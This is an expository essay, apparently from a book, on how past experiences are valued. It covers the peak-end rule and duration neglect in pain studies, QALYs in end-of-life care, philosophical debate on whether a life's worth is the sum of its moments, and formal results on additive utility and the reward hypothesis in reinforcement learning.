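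After 60 seconds, the average reading was 8.4 in the short trial and 8.3 in the long one. In the long trial, it then fell by about 2.7 points during the extra half-minute, which most students still found unpleasant. The long trial therefore included all the discomfort of the short one, plus more. The students expected a third trial, and when the experimenter let them choose which of the first two to repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the long one. In a repeat of the experiment without the dial, 24 of 37 people did.

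The milder ending seems to explain the choice. Among the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points at the end, 17 chose the long trial. The other 11 felt little or no improvement, and only five of them chose it.

On average, the students also said, wrongly, that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall. Just over half knew that it had lasted longer, but this knowledge had little influence on their choices, which correlated 0.80 with their comparison of overall discomfort and only 0.16 with their comparison of length.

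Kahneman and colleagues concluded that the students had made a mistake. None of the students mentioned an advantage of the long trial that would have made the extra pain worthwhile. The researchers also doubted that a student offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have preferred to keep his hand in the water.

### The peak-end rule and duration neglect

According to the *peak-end rule*, people judge a past episode by roughly the average of its most intense moment and its last moment. *Duration neglect* is the related finding that the length of the episode makes little difference to the judgement. If $d(t)$ is a person's discomfort at time $t$, the total discomfort and a simple version of the remembered discomfort are

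$$D_{\text{total}} = \int_0^T d(t)\,dt \qquad D_{\text{remembered}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\max_t d(t) + d(T)\Big]$$

If we take the reading at 60 seconds as the peak, the second formula gives about 8.4 for the short cold-water trial and 7.0 for the long one.

The rule came partly from an earlier experiment by Varey and Kahneman, which Kahneman and colleagues summarise. People saw discomfort ratings that someone had supposedly made every five minutes during an unpleasant experience, such as listening to loud drilling. They judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8. The longer series has a larger sum (19 versus 15) but a lower peak-end average (6 versus 8). Across all the series, the peak and the end together explained 94% of the variation in people's judgements, and adding the duration explained only another 3%.

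In terms of state augmentation, a memory that follows the peak-end rule has two entries, the worst level of pain so far and the present level. It includes no running total, so it is a poor score for anyone who wants to reduce pain. Suppose a procedure involves ten minutes of pain at level 8, and remembered pain is the average of the two entries. Adding ten minutes at level 2 raises the total from 80 to 100 but lowers the remembered pain from 8 to 5. Cutting the original procedure to five minutes would halve the total but leave the remembered pain at 8. A doctor who cared only about the memory would therefore prefer to add the ten milder minutes and would see no benefit in cutting the original procedure to five.

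### Tests during medical procedures

Cold water in a laboratory causes mild, artificial pain. In *Patients' memories of painful medical treatments* (1996), Redelmeier and Kahneman studied pain during medical procedures. They followed 154 people having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera, and 133 having lithotripsy, which breaks up kidney stones with shock waves. The patients reported their pain during the procedure and later judged its total. Their judgements correlated with the worst pain and the pain of the last three minutes. The colonoscopies lasted from 4 to 69 minutes, but patients did not remember the long ones as particularly bad.

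These correlations don't prove that a milder ending improves the memory, because patients with mild endings may have differed in other ways. *Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) addressed this problem with a randomised trial of 682 patients. Near the end of each examination, the staff opened a sealed envelope. For about half the patients, the instructions inside were to leave the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it, which is uncomfortable but hurts less than moving it. The patients didn't know which group they were in.

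| Measure | Standard procedure | Extended procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Average pain in the final three minutes (0–10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Worst pain (0–10) | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Average pain (0–10) | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Length in minutes | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Remembered discomfort (0–10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Ranked colonoscopy worst of eight unpleasant experiences | 14.0% | 8.3% |
| Returned for another colonoscopy (median follow-up 5.3 years) | 48% | 53% |

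The milder ending improved patients' memories of the procedure by about a tenth, but its effect on whether they came back is less certain. Chance could easily explain the difference in return rates (48% versus 53%), which became statistically significant only after Redelmeier and colleagues adjusted for previous colonoscopies, the reason for the examination and any abnormal findings.

The trial doesn't show that patients remembered a larger total of pain as a smaller one. The patients' average pain was almost uncorrelated with the length of the procedure, so multiplying each group's mean pain by its mean length gives a reasonable estimate of its total, which is 99 for the standard procedure and 97 for the extended one. The extra minutes can't have reduced anyone's total pain, but they added so little that small chance differences between the groups hid the increase. The cold-water experiment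 is better evidence that people can prefer a larger total.

The trial also fits the peak-end rule less closely than its main result suggests. Remembered discomfort correlated 0.56 with average pain, 0.44 with the worst pain, 0.33 with final pain and 0.32 with initial pain. Final pain therefore predicted the memory about as well as initial pain did, and average pain predicted it better than either. Duration neglect was well supported, with a correlation of only 0.10 between duration and remembered discomfort. Nearly nine in ten patients had taken midazolam, a sedative that can impair memory, but duration mattered just as little among patients who received no drugs.

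### Later evidence for and against the rule

Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All’s well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 results from earlier studies. Peak-end scores correlated 0.58 with people's later judgements (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.66), while the effect of duration was close to zero. The simple average of all the moments correlated with those judgements about as strongly. The two measures are hard to separate because an episode with a bad peak usually has a bad average too. In two earlier studies of daily life, peaks correlated about 0.8 with the average.

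Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, tested whether peaks and ends affect remembered happiness beyond the effect of the average. They contacted 1,889 people at four or five random times a day for four weeks, collected 131,575 reports of momentary well-being, and then asked the participants how happy they had been. Peaks and ends influenced the answers more than their share of the period would justify. But the effect depended on the wording of the question, and the best or last week had more influence than the best or last moment.

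A Swedish trial found no benefit from a milder ending. Elmberg and Ekström (2020), in *Effect of the trajectory of exertional breathlessness on symptom recall and anticipation*, studied 92 adults who pedalled an exercise bicycle until they could not continue. Half then stopped, and half pedalled for two more minutes at about half the workload. The second group finished almost a point less breathless on a ten-point scale. Half an hour later, they rated their breathlessness during the test at 5.5 and the others rated theirs at 5.7, a difference easily explained by chance. Peak breathlessness predicted the remembered rating, and adding breathlessness at the end did not improve the prediction.

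The trial is evidence against a large effect of endings on remembered breathlessness, but it was too small to rule out a modest one. Its confidence interval runs from a 0.45-point worsening to a 0.90-point improvement, which includes the half-point improvement in the colonoscopy trial.

Other studies suggest that the rule works best for short, intense episodes and recent memories. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (2026) describes research in which the influence of peaks and ends weakened somewhere between three and seven weeks after the event. By then, people relied more on their general knowledge of what such events are like. The paper also cites a study of whole days in three countries, where people largely ignored the ends. The average of the day's moments, weighted by duration, best predicted their judgements.

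An average weighted by duration still doesn't measure the total, because it gives one good hour the same value as ten equally good hours. In the experiment reported in *Mental effort and discomfort*, people's average, peak and final discomfort during a demanding mental task each helped to predict what they remembered, but their total discomfort did not. So memory is a fair guide to how intense an episode was, but a poor one to the total amount experienced.

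Some proposals would measure health benefits by what patients remember. *Measuring Experienced Utility in the Context of Health Economic Evaluation* (2025) discusses estimating a patient's whole experience from only its peak and end, which is convenient, but warns that this leaves out less striking moments that still matter. Those two readings might summarise a short dental appointment well enough, but they can't distinguish a week of moderate pain from a month of it.

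### Feelings that outlast the memory of their cause

An experience can also keep affecting someone who has forgotten nearly all of it. In *Sustained experience of emotion after loss of memory in patients with amnesia*, Feinstein, Duff and Tranel (2010) studied five patients with severe amnesia from damage to the hippocampus, a brain region that forms new memories of events. The patients watched sad film clips on one day and happy ones on another. On a memory test five to ten minutes after the clips, they remembered few details, if any, according to Scientific American's *Happy or sad, emotions persisted beyond remembering an event*. They still felt sad or happy 20 to 30 minutes after watching.

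The healthy people in the comparison group stayed happy for about as long as the patients, but their sadness faded sooner, according to a summary by Memory Key, a website about memory. The summary suggests that forgetting an unhappy event may prolong its effects. Five patients are far too few to establish that, but the result is a reason to worry that the surgeon's drug might erase the memory of pain and still leave the patient distressed for reasons she can't identify.

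Guzmán-Vélez, Feinstein and Tranel (2014), in *Feelings Without Memory in Alzheimer Disease*, repeated the experiment with 17 people who probably had Alzheimer's disease and 17 healthy people of similar age, sex and education. According to the magazine Discover, four patients could recall nothing about the sad films, but all four still felt sad after the memory test and three still felt sad half an hour later. Guzmán-Vélez and colleagues concluded that carers should try to create positive emotional experiences for people with the disease.

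These studies give the daughter who sings with her father reason to hope that he will have a better evening, although he won't know why. Medical Xpress (2014) draws the same lesson about neglect, which may go on affecting how nursing home residents feel after they have forgotten it. But the evidence covers only about half an hour, and the participants had less advanced dementia than the father. Ten of the 17 patients had very mild dementia and seven had mild dementia, according to *Robust følelsesmæssig erindring ved Alzheimers sygdom*, an article from the Danish dementia centre, Videnscenter for Demens.

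The studies show that an experience can leave a trace even after it is forgotten. If the evaluation stops 20 minutes after the daughter leaves, her father's mood may well be part of the end state, in which case the visit doesn't count as a transient good. If it stops the next morning, the mood may have gone. Even while the mood lasts, it is a weak measure of the visit. Film clips alone produced feelings that could last half an hour, so we can't tell from a cheerful mood at four o'clock whether the father spent an hour singing with his daughter or watched some comedy clips.

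### People who will have no later memory

A dying patient will not live to remember her last afternoon. If an episode were worth only what the person later remembers of it, that afternoon would have no value to her, however she spent it. We could instead measure its value by what she would have remembered if she had lived, but a hypothetical memory has the same faults as a real one.

For the patient with ten days to live, a day with comfort is worth +1 and a day of distress −4. In one history, she is in distress for nine days and comfortable on the tenth. In another, she is in distress only on the first day. The peak-end rule averages the worst day and the last day, so it gives both histories $\tfrac12(-4 + 1) = -1.5$, although their daily sums are −35 and 5. A carer who relied on the hypothetical memory would rate the two histories equally, even though the first contains eight more days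 of avoidable distress.

Researchers often ask relatives to look back after a patient's death, because many patients are too ill to answer questions near the end and those who can answer may not be typical. Even in Temel and colleagues' trial, which started soon after diagnosis, some patients died before the twelve-week questionnaires.

How well relatives can answer for a patient depends on the question. In *Judging the Quality of Care at the End of Life* (2003), McPherson and Addington-Hall reviewed studies that compared patients' answers with those of relatives and other proxies. Proxies agreed well with patients about the quality of services and about symptoms that others can see. They agreed least about pain, anxiety and depression, which comfort is supposed to relieve.

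Being present doesn't protect an observer from the biases of memory. In the early colonoscopy research, the doctor and nurse also judged each patient's overall discomfort, without seeing the patient's own ratings. Kahneman and colleagues report that these judgements likewise reflected the worst and last moments and not the procedure's length. A daughter who saw her father's last bad night may give it more weight than the quiet fortnight before it, though a result about colonoscopy may not carry over unchanged to bereavement.

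In the delirium study that Hui and colleagues cite, family carers were more distressed than the patients, so a relative who describes a terrible death may partly be describing how terrible it was to watch. A survey of relatives also can't detect a convincing lie, such as the hospital's false story about a nurse holding the patient's hand.

These surveys are still worth doing, because without them hospitals would know even less about patients who are too ill to speak, and because relatives' own suffering also matters. But a hospital that wants to know how patients feel should ask them while they can answer and, near the end, also record what staff and relatives observe at the time.

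### Which judgement should count?

The psychologists' results leave a disagreement about value. People often describe it as a conflict between an "experiencing self", which lives through each moment, and a "remembering self", which looks back and makes the decisions. Both are the same person, who may give different answers at different times.

One reason to defer to memory is respect for people's choices. The students in the cold-water experiment had been through both trials, and we usually think that someone who has tried two options is better placed to choose than someone who has only read about them. Another reason is that memories last, so a patient may spend half an hour in the examination room and years remembering it. Patients who ranked colonoscopy as their worst experience were also less likely to return for another than those who ranked it the least bad (45% compared with 64%).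 For a patient at risk of cancer, that difference could matter more than a few minutes of mild discomfort.

A good reply is that the students were wrong about the long trial. They said it had involved less discomfort, not that they had accepted more discomfort for the sake of a better ending. A choice based on a false belief about how much something hurt is limited evidence of how much it hurt. If a student heard the true comparison and still preferred the long trial because he cared about how things end, his preference would be much harder to dismiss. Daily Philosophy's *The Memories of Our Experiences* makes the related point that a dreadful screech at the end of a recording may spoil the memory of the music, but it can't change how the music sounded before.

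Momentary ratings can also be wrong. A student who turns a dial to 8 is judging his discomfort, and two people may use the same number for different feelings. But the dial at least records the discomfort as it occurs, and comparing the two trials didn't require precise ratings, since one trial included the whole of the other. There is also reason to count the moments whether or not the person later approves of them, as with the pain that the surgeon's drug erases from memory.

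Kahneman and colleagues asked whether a doctor may prolong a painful procedure only to improve the patient's memory of it. They expected few patients to consent in advance, even though many who had experienced both versions might choose to repeat the longer one, and they left open which preference should prevail. Armitage (2025), in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, argues against doing it secretly. Patients would probably consider the extra pain important, so hiding it would keep them from making an informed decision. Telling them might weaken the effect on memory, though nobody has tested this. Armitage also points out that the doctor would be using the pain as a means to a benefit and could not excuse it as a side effect.

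Someone who thinks that only the moments count can give weight to memory, because remembering is also an experience. Suppose the extra minutes of the longer procedure add 5 points of discomfort, and the better memory spares the patient 0.1 points of unpleasant recollection a day. She is better off overall if she lives more than 50 days. For a patient with two days to live, the same minutes add 5 points of discomfort and prevent only 0.2. Someone who treated memory as decisive would have to recommend the longer procedure to both patients.

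## Is a history worth the sum of its moments?

Scoring a history requires a rule for turning its moments into one number. For the patient with ten days to live, the totals of 10 and −40 came from adding up the days. Addition is simple, but it assumes that a good day is worth the same wherever it falls and whatever came before it. Economists have worked out what this assumption requires, and some philosophers think it is false.

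### The additive view

In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a machine that continually recorded how much pleasure a person felt and drew the result as a curve. The person's happiness between two times would be the area between the curve and the zero line. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, worked out when such an area is the right measure. They call the pleasure or pain of a single moment its *instant utility*, with 0 for a moment that is neither good nor bad. A *utility profile* gives the instant utility at each moment of an episode. Their theory has three main axioms:

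- *Neutral time:* adding a neutral period to a profile doesn't change its total utility.
- *Better moments:* raising instant utility at any moment doesn't lower the total.
- *Better parts:* if a profile consists of two parts, replacing one of them with a part that has a higher total raises the total of the whole.

Let $w(t)$ be instant utility at time $t$. If a ranking of profiles is complete, transitive and continuous, it satisfies the three axioms exactly when it follows the size of

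$$\int_0^T v(w(t))\,dt$$

where $v$ is a function that never decreases and has $v(0) = 0$.

The proof divides an afternoon into three or more equal periods and keeps instant utility constant within each. The better-parts axiom implies that when two afternoons differ only in some periods, the other periods don't affect which afternoon is better. A 1968 theorem by the economist W. M. Gorman then implies that the value of the afternoon is a sum with one term per period. The neutral-time axiom makes a pleasant hour in an otherwise neutral afternoon worth the same at two o'clock as at four, so every period has the same value function. Dividing the afternoon into ever shorter periods turns the sum into the integral.

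The theorem needs $v$ because ratings might only rank moments. A pain of 8 is worse than a pain of 4, but we can't infer from this whether one minute at 8 is worse than two minutes at 4. $v$ becomes unnecessary if we add the axiom that two profiles keep their order when we raise both by the same amount for the same length of time.

To see why, suppose two identical histories each consist of an hour at level 3 followed by a neutral hour. We raise the neutral hour by 2 in one history and the hour at level 3 by 2 in the other. The histories were equally good before, so they still are, and $v(3) + v(2) = v(5)$. The same reasoning applies to any two levels, so $v$ is linear and total utility is the integral of $w$.

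Under either version, the total depends only on how long the person spends at each level, not on the order of the moments. Adding an unpleasant period never raises the total, so the students who chose the longer cold-water trial did not choose the higher total.

An obvious objection is that the value of an activity often depends on what came before it. Someone may enjoy a strenuous walk more than a book this afternoon if she spent the morning sitting at a computer, but not if she spent it playing tennis. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin agree, which is why they add up instant utilities rather than activities. If the tennis has tired her, she will enjoy the walk less, and her profile for the afternoon will be lower. Similarly, the last eight bars of a quartet may please the audience so much because of the music before them, and the profile includes that extra pleasure. This reply works only if instant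 utility captures everything that matters about a moment.

### Quality-adjusted life years

Health economists routinely use an additive measure to compare treatments. A *quality-adjusted life year* (QALY) is a year of life multiplied by a weight for its quality, where 1 is full health and 0 is death. Some scales give negative weights to states that people consider worse than death. The weights usually come from surveys that ask members of the public to judge descriptions of health states, so they don't directly measure how patients feel.

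Suppose better care raises a dying patient's quality of life from 0.3 to 0.6 for her last two weeks and doesn't change when she dies. The gain is

$$(0.6 - 0.3) \times \frac{14}{365} \approx 0.0115 \text{ QALYs}$$

Even an improvement from 0 to 1 would add only 0.038 QALYs over two weeks. A drug that gives someone three more months of life at a weight of 0.5 adds 0.125 QALYs, almost eleven times as much as the better care.

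A small gain can still be worth paying for. If a health service will spend £30,000 per QALY, it should spend up to £345 on the patient's two weeks of better care. At £25 an hour, that would pay for almost an hour of a nurse's company each day. An end-state utility would not justify any of this spending, because it would score only the empty room afterwards.

Health economists who study palliative care have several objections to using QALYs near the end of life. One is that time becomes more valuable when little of it is left. A patient may need her last two weeks to say goodbye or settle a quarrel, and two weeks ten years earlier would not have served the same purpose. In 2009 Charles Normand proposed a separate "palliative care yardstick", partly for this reason.

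A defender of QALYs can reply that if those weeks are better because of what the patient does in them, they should have a higher quality weight, and we can still add the weeks up. The objection is more radical if it means that an equally good week counts for more just because death is near. Then a week of relief for a dying patient would take priority over the same relief for someone who faces twenty more years of pain, and it is hard to see why the second patient's week should count for less.

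Another objection is that the usual questionnaires miss much of what palliative care provides. The EQ-5D, which is widely used, covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression, but not whether the patient has company or feels ready to die. This is a serious problem in practice, but it concerns the weights. Researchers have responded by designing questionnaires for people near the end of life, and any better weights these produce can be summed in the same way.

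Economists also often leave the family out of QALY calculations. If a calm death raises a daughter's quality of life by 0.02 for the following year, she gains 0.02 QALYs, more than the 0.0115 her mother gained. Economists can include such effects, but they have to decide how many relatives to count and how to treat patients who have none.

Some health services have given extra weight to gains near the end of life. In 2009 NICE, the body that advises England's health service on which treatments to fund, began giving extra weight to treatments for people with a short life expectancy. But a treatment normally had to extend life by at least three months to qualify, so treatments that only improved comfort were usually excluded. In 2022 NICE replaced this rule with a weight of up to 1.7 for the most severe conditions. The maximum weight would raise 0.0115 to about 0.020.

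These weights mainly reflect a view about which patients should have priority. They don't show whether one patient's good and bad days can be summed, because a health service could give every dying patient's QALYs a weight of 1.7 and still add up each patient's days in the ordinary way.

### Two lives with equal sums

The philosopher David Velleman thinks adding up moments leaves something out, however well we measure them. In *Well-Being and Time* (1991), he describes two lives. One begins with deprivation and a troubled youth, improves in middle age and ends in a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a happy childhood and early triumphs, then declines into a miserable old age. Even if each moment in one life matches an equally good moment in the other, so that the sums are equal, Velleman expects most people to think the improving life is better.

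The same comparison applies to ten days on a ward. Five days of distress followed by five of comfort sum to $5 \times (-4) + 5 \times 1 = -15$, and so do five days of comfort followed by five of distress. Both histories end with the same empty room. If the order matters, neither the sum nor the end state reflects it.

Velleman claims only that it is reasonable to judge the improving life better, whereas the additive view rules out this judgement before we have considered the lives. He adds that if well-being were additive, each good year of childhood would permanently raise the lowest value that a person's whole life could have. But when we read the early chapters of a biography, we don't usually think that they have set limits on how well or badly the life can turn out.

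The philosopher Michael Slote suggested that goods count for more when they come late in life. Velleman disagrees. He imagines offering a politician ten years of success, either in his thirties or in his fifties, without telling him anything else about his life. The politician might well be indifferent, but he would care much more if he knew that the later success would be the reward for a long climb and the earlier one the start of a decline. Velleman thinks that later events can change the meaning of earlier ones, and that an event's meaning affects how much it adds to the value of the life.

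So a politician's years of hard work may contribute more to his life if they lead to an election victory than if he wins the lottery and retires, even if he is equally well off afterwards. Velleman also compares two people who suffer the same misfortune. One learns a lesson from it, and the other learns an equally valuable lesson from an encyclopedia. Adding up the moments of each life counts the two lessons equally, but Velleman thinks that learning from the misfortune *redeems* it, while learning from the encyclopedia only makes up for it.

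### In defence of adding up

One reply is that people don't imagine two lives with equal sums. They may assume that someone in a peaceful retirement enjoys looking back on her progress, or that misery hurts more after a happy youth. Velleman doubts that this explains the preference. He thinks we would explain preferring the improving life by saying that it is better for a life to get better, without claiming that old age has higher highs or lower lows.

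People's preference for lives that end well may not settle the matter. It could come from the same habit of judging an episode by its ending that led students to choose the longer cold-water trial. But the students were wrong about which trial had hurt more, whereas Velleman's readers know that the sums are equal. So the experiment gives us reason to be suspicious of the preference but doesn't show that it's a mistake.

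Another work titled *Well-Being and Time* offers a stricter defence. Its author argues that we should add the good in a life and subtract the bad, that no period inherently counts for less than another, and that the story of a life matters only when it affects the person's experience. If the lottery winner feels that his years of campaigning were wasted, that feeling lowers the sum, but there is nothing to subtract if he never thinks about them again.

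This answer is clear, but people who care about more than experience will reject it. Someone who thinks it would be bad for you if your spouse only pretended to love you, even if you never found out, already believes that a life can go worse without feeling worse. That person might also think that wasted effort is bad for the politician whether or not it bothers him.

Other philosophers try to defend the sum with a richer account of what makes each moment good. In *A new well-being atomism*, Hersch and Weltman defend *atomism*, the view that the value of a life depends only on the value of each of its moments. They argue that a suitable account of momentary well-being can capture the relationships and narratives that critics accuse atomists of missing.

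Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, makes a more specific proposal, which Brown sets out and criticises in *Additive Value and the Shape of a Life*. Dorsey accepts that the relations between events matter, but thinks they can do so by affecting how well someone is doing at a particular moment. Suppose a man wanders into a room full of college athletes and happens to win the Heisman Trophy, American college football's highest award. Dorsey thinks this moment is less good for him than it would be for a player who had trained for years. The training makes the moment of winning better, and we can then add up the moments as before.

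Brown replies that if later success can redeem early hardship, and events can affect a life's value only by affecting the value of some moment, then later events must also be able to change how well off someone was years before. Suppose the player becomes so arrogant that he loses all his friends at a party a year after his win. The win might then have been much less good for him than it seemed. Brown finds this implausible, because it would mean we could never know how well someone was doing until their life was over.

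He also thinks that Dorsey's proposal undermines the example of the two lives. If the equal sums already include the value of the improving story, the additive view implies that the lives are equally good and that the preference that started the debate is mistaken. If the sums leave it out, including it gives the improving life a larger sum. An additive theorist can consistently accept this second possibility and say that the sums were equal only before we counted the stories. But this concedes that we can't work out the value of a moment by looking at that moment alone.

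### How a situation came about

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick gave a different reason for looking at the past, based on justice in what people own. He distinguished *end-result principles*, which judge a distribution by its structure, such as how equal it is or how much welfare it produces, from *historical principles*, which judge it by how it came about. If two people have identical bicycles, but one bought hers and the other stole his, a historical principle can treat them differently.

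Nozick held that people are entitled to what they acquired fairly in the first place, what others freely gave or sold to them, and what they receive to correct a past injustice. In his best-known example, a million fans each choose to pay 25 cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, which makes him $250,000 richer. Nozick argued that if the original distribution was just, the new one is too, even if it is much less equal.

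Nozick's distinction differs from the one between scoring histories and scoring end states. He pointed out that a principle remains unhistorical even if it covers a whole series of distributions over time, for example by giving someone more now because she had less before. An additive objective can therefore count every moment of a history and still leave out what Nozick cared about.

Suppose two patients both want the bed by the window. In one history, the staff draw lots and the first patient wins. In the other, she gets the bed by bribing a porter. If each patient's comfort at every moment is the same in both histories, the sum of their comfort is also the same, but most people would still object to the bribe.

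An additive objective can include this objection by giving the bribe a value of, say, −3. That is enough if only the act is wrong. But someone who agrees with Nozick may think that the patient is not entitled to the bed on any later day either, until somebody corrects the wrong. The value of those days then depends on how she got the bed, so the state has to record that. The objective can then be a sum again.

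Critics of Nozick object that a distribution can have a perfectly fair history and still leave some people destitute. Many people care about both how a situation came about and how well people fare in it. A utility functional can include both, but it doesn't determine how much each should count.

### A multiplier on the future

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh show exactly which assumptions are needed to get from expected utility to a plain sum. They start with von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms and add *memorylessness*, which lets someone ignore the past when comparing possible futures. For example, if the patient would prefer music to reading this evening after a pleasant afternoon, she must also prefer it after a painful one, provided her present state is the same.

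Many people would expect this condition to give a sum of rewards, but it allows something more general. Each step has a reward $r$ and a positive multiplier $m$, and the utility of a history is

$$u(\text{first step, then the rest}) = r + m\,u(\text{the rest})$$

with a utility of 0 for a history with no steps. The argument is short. Memorylessness means that putting a step in front of every possible future leaves the ranking of gambles over those futures unchanged. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, two utility scales that rank all gambles in the same way can differ only in their zero point and unit. Putting the step in front can therefore only add a constant, which is $r$, and multiply by a positive number, which is $m$.

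Suppose an hour of pain has $r = -4$ and $m = 1.5$, and an hour of comfort has $r = 6$ and $m = 1$. Whatever follows an hour of pain then counts 1.5 times as much.

| Order | With the multiplier | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|
| Pain, then comfort | −4 + 1.5 × 6 = 5 | 2 |
| Comfort, then pain | 6 + 1 × (−4) = 2 | 2 |

This rule fits Velleman's view that it is better for things to improve. But the multiplier applies to everything that follows, including more pain. Two hours of pain are worth $-4 + 1.5 \times (-4) = -10$, whereas the plain sum is −8. The multipliers also compound. Three hours of pain followed by three of comfort are worth 41.75, and the reverse order is worth −1, although the plain sum is 6 in both cases.

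The rule also breaks the better-parts axiom. Suppose a mild ache has $r = -3$ and $m = 1$. On its own, it is better than the hour of pain, but followed by comfort it is worth 3, while the pain followed by comfort is worth 5. Anyone who followed this rule and knew that comfort was coming would choose the worse pain. Velleman could sensibly reply that hardship has to play the right part in a life, and that needless pain before a treat does not. But a fixed multiplier for each hour of pain can't express that difference.

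The best-known use of multipliers is discounting, where every step has the same $m$ below 1.

To get a plain sum, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh replace memorylessness with their stronger *additivity* axiom. It allows us to change the earlier part of a history inside a gamble without affecting comparisons between gambles. We can see why this forces $m = 1$ by comparing two coin flips:

- *Both or neither:* heads brings pain followed by comfort, and tails brings nothing.
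- *One or the other:* heads brings pain alone, and tails brings comfort alone.

In general, the first gamble is worth $\tfrac12(r + m\,u)$ and the second $\tfrac12(r + u)$, where $r$ and $m$ belong to the pain and $u$ is the utility of the comfort. If we remove the pain from both gambles, each is an even chance of comfort or nothing, so they are equally good. Additivity requires them to stay equally good when we put the pain back, so $r + m\,u = r + u$. Since $u$ isn't zero, $m$ must be 1.

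With a multiplier of 1.5, "both or neither" is worth 2.5 and "one or the other" is worth 1. Choosing between these coin flips therefore shows whether someone values a history by adding up the rewards of its moments. A person who prefers "both or neither" because the comfort would redeem the pain is not simply adding these rewards.

Some of Velleman's judgements conflict even with memorylessness. Suppose a man who has never been interested in politics would rather win the lottery than an election, but would prefer the election if he had campaigned for twenty years. His ranking of possible futures then depends on his past. Neither a reward nor a multiplier can represent this unless the state records that he campaigned.

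### Which goals can a sum of rewards express?

AI researchers have debated a similar question in discussing the *reward hypothesis*, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed. It holds that we can treat every goal as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. In practice, researchers usually use a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the current state and action, and sometimes the next state.

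In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered three ways to specify a task: listing the acceptable policies, ranking policies, or ranking whole histories. They proved that for each of these there are tasks that no Markov reward can express. In one example, a robot on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever that is. No reward that depends only on the robot's position and move makes the four policies that do this better than all the others.

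Suppose, for example, that a robot on a ward can read to a patient in the morning and in the evening. She enjoys being read to once a day, but twice tires her, so the designer wants the robot to read exactly once. Let $a$ be the extra reward for reading in the morning over not reading, and $b$ the same for the evening. Reading once at either time must earn more than not reading at all, so $a$ and $b$ must both be positive. But then reading twice earns an extra $a + b$, which is more than either $a$ or $b$, so the robot will read twice and tire her.

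A sum of rewards can express the reading task once the state records whether the robot has already read to her that day, because the evening reward can then depend on that record. The objectives that such a sum can express therefore depend on what the state includes.

Abel and colleagues also developed efficient algorithms that find a suitable Markov reward for a task or show that none exists. They tested randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies in small worlds, most of them with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could express only some of the sets, and usually fewer when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. A designer also has to know which world the agent will act in, because a task may be expressible in each of two worlds even though no single reward expresses it in both.

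Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, asked what a person's goals must be like for the hypothesis to hold. They added one axiom to von Neumann and Morgenstern's four and proved that all five hold exactly when the utility of a history has the form

$$u(\text{first step, then the rest}) = r + \gamma\,u(\text{the rest})$$

where $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and can differ from step to step. When $\gamma$ is always 1, their axiom amounts to the coin-flip test. Someone who faces two histories with equal probability must not care which of them has an extra step put in front of it. A multiplier of 1.5 is outside this range, but Bowling and colleagues show that if $\gamma$ can be any non-negative number, their axiom is equivalent to memorylessness.

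Their result also explains the earlier counterexamples. Tasks like reading exactly once violate the new axiom, because the value of reading in the evening depends on whether the agent already read in the morning. In other counterexamples, the designer cares what an agent would do in a situation it never reaches. Bowling and colleagues exclude such goals by assuming that two policies are equally good if they lead to the same histories with the same probabilities.

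If a reward can depend on the whole past, however, every utility functional is a sum. Bowling and colleagues note that we can define the reward for a step as the change it makes to the utility of the history so far:

$$r(\text{step} \mid \text{past}) = u(\text{past, then step}) - u(\text{past})$$

For example, suppose an afternoon is worth as much as its worst hour, and its three hours are worth 5, 3 and 4. The utility so far is 5 after the first hour, 3 after the second and 3 after the third. The rewards are therefore 5, −2 and 0, which add up to 3. The last hour was worth 4, but its reward is 0 because the worst hour was still worth 3.

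The claim that a history is worth the sum of its moments therefore has little content until we say what the value of a moment may depend on. The same is true in the philosophical debate. If the value of the day a politician wins an election can depend on his twenty years of campaigning, we can describe Velleman's judgements with a sum. We don't need the retroactive changes that Brown finds implausible, because we can count the redemption of the earlier years as part of the value of the day he wins. But that number no longer measures how well off the politician is on that day in the ordinary sense, which is what Velleman meant by momentary well-being.

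Some goals are hard to express as a sum for other reasons. Bowling and colleagues discuss one kind, goals that penalise variation. Suppose chance makes a patient's morning worth 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a nurse can then make the afternoon worth 0 or 1. The nurse wants to maximise the day's average total value minus three times the variance of that total. If the nurse makes every afternoon worth 1, the average is 1.5 and the variance is 0.25, so the score is 0.75. If the nurse makes the afternoon worth 1 only after a morning worth 0, every day is worth 1 and the score is 1. The best choice at noon therefore depends on how the morning went, even if the patient is otherwise the same in both cases. This is also a reason to doubt the goal, which rewards the nurse for making the afternoon worse after a good morning.

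*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives conditions under which Markov rewards can express risk-sensitive tasks, tasks with several objectives, and *modal* tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. For example, a patient may want to be able to ring for someone at any hour, even if she never does. Two afternoons in which she doesn't ring can differ in value because the bell was broken during one of them. A Markov reward can reflect this difference only if the description of each moment includes whether the bell works.

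### Preferences that change with experience

Memorylessness is a strong condition, because what people want often depends on what they have been through. Haskell's 2026 work on history-dependent preferences drops this condition but still requires *dynamic consistency*, which roughly means that if one plan will look at least as good as another whatever happens next, it must look at least as good now. Under this and several other conditions, we can still calculate a plan's value one step at a time, though the rule for combining the present with the future may change with the person's past.

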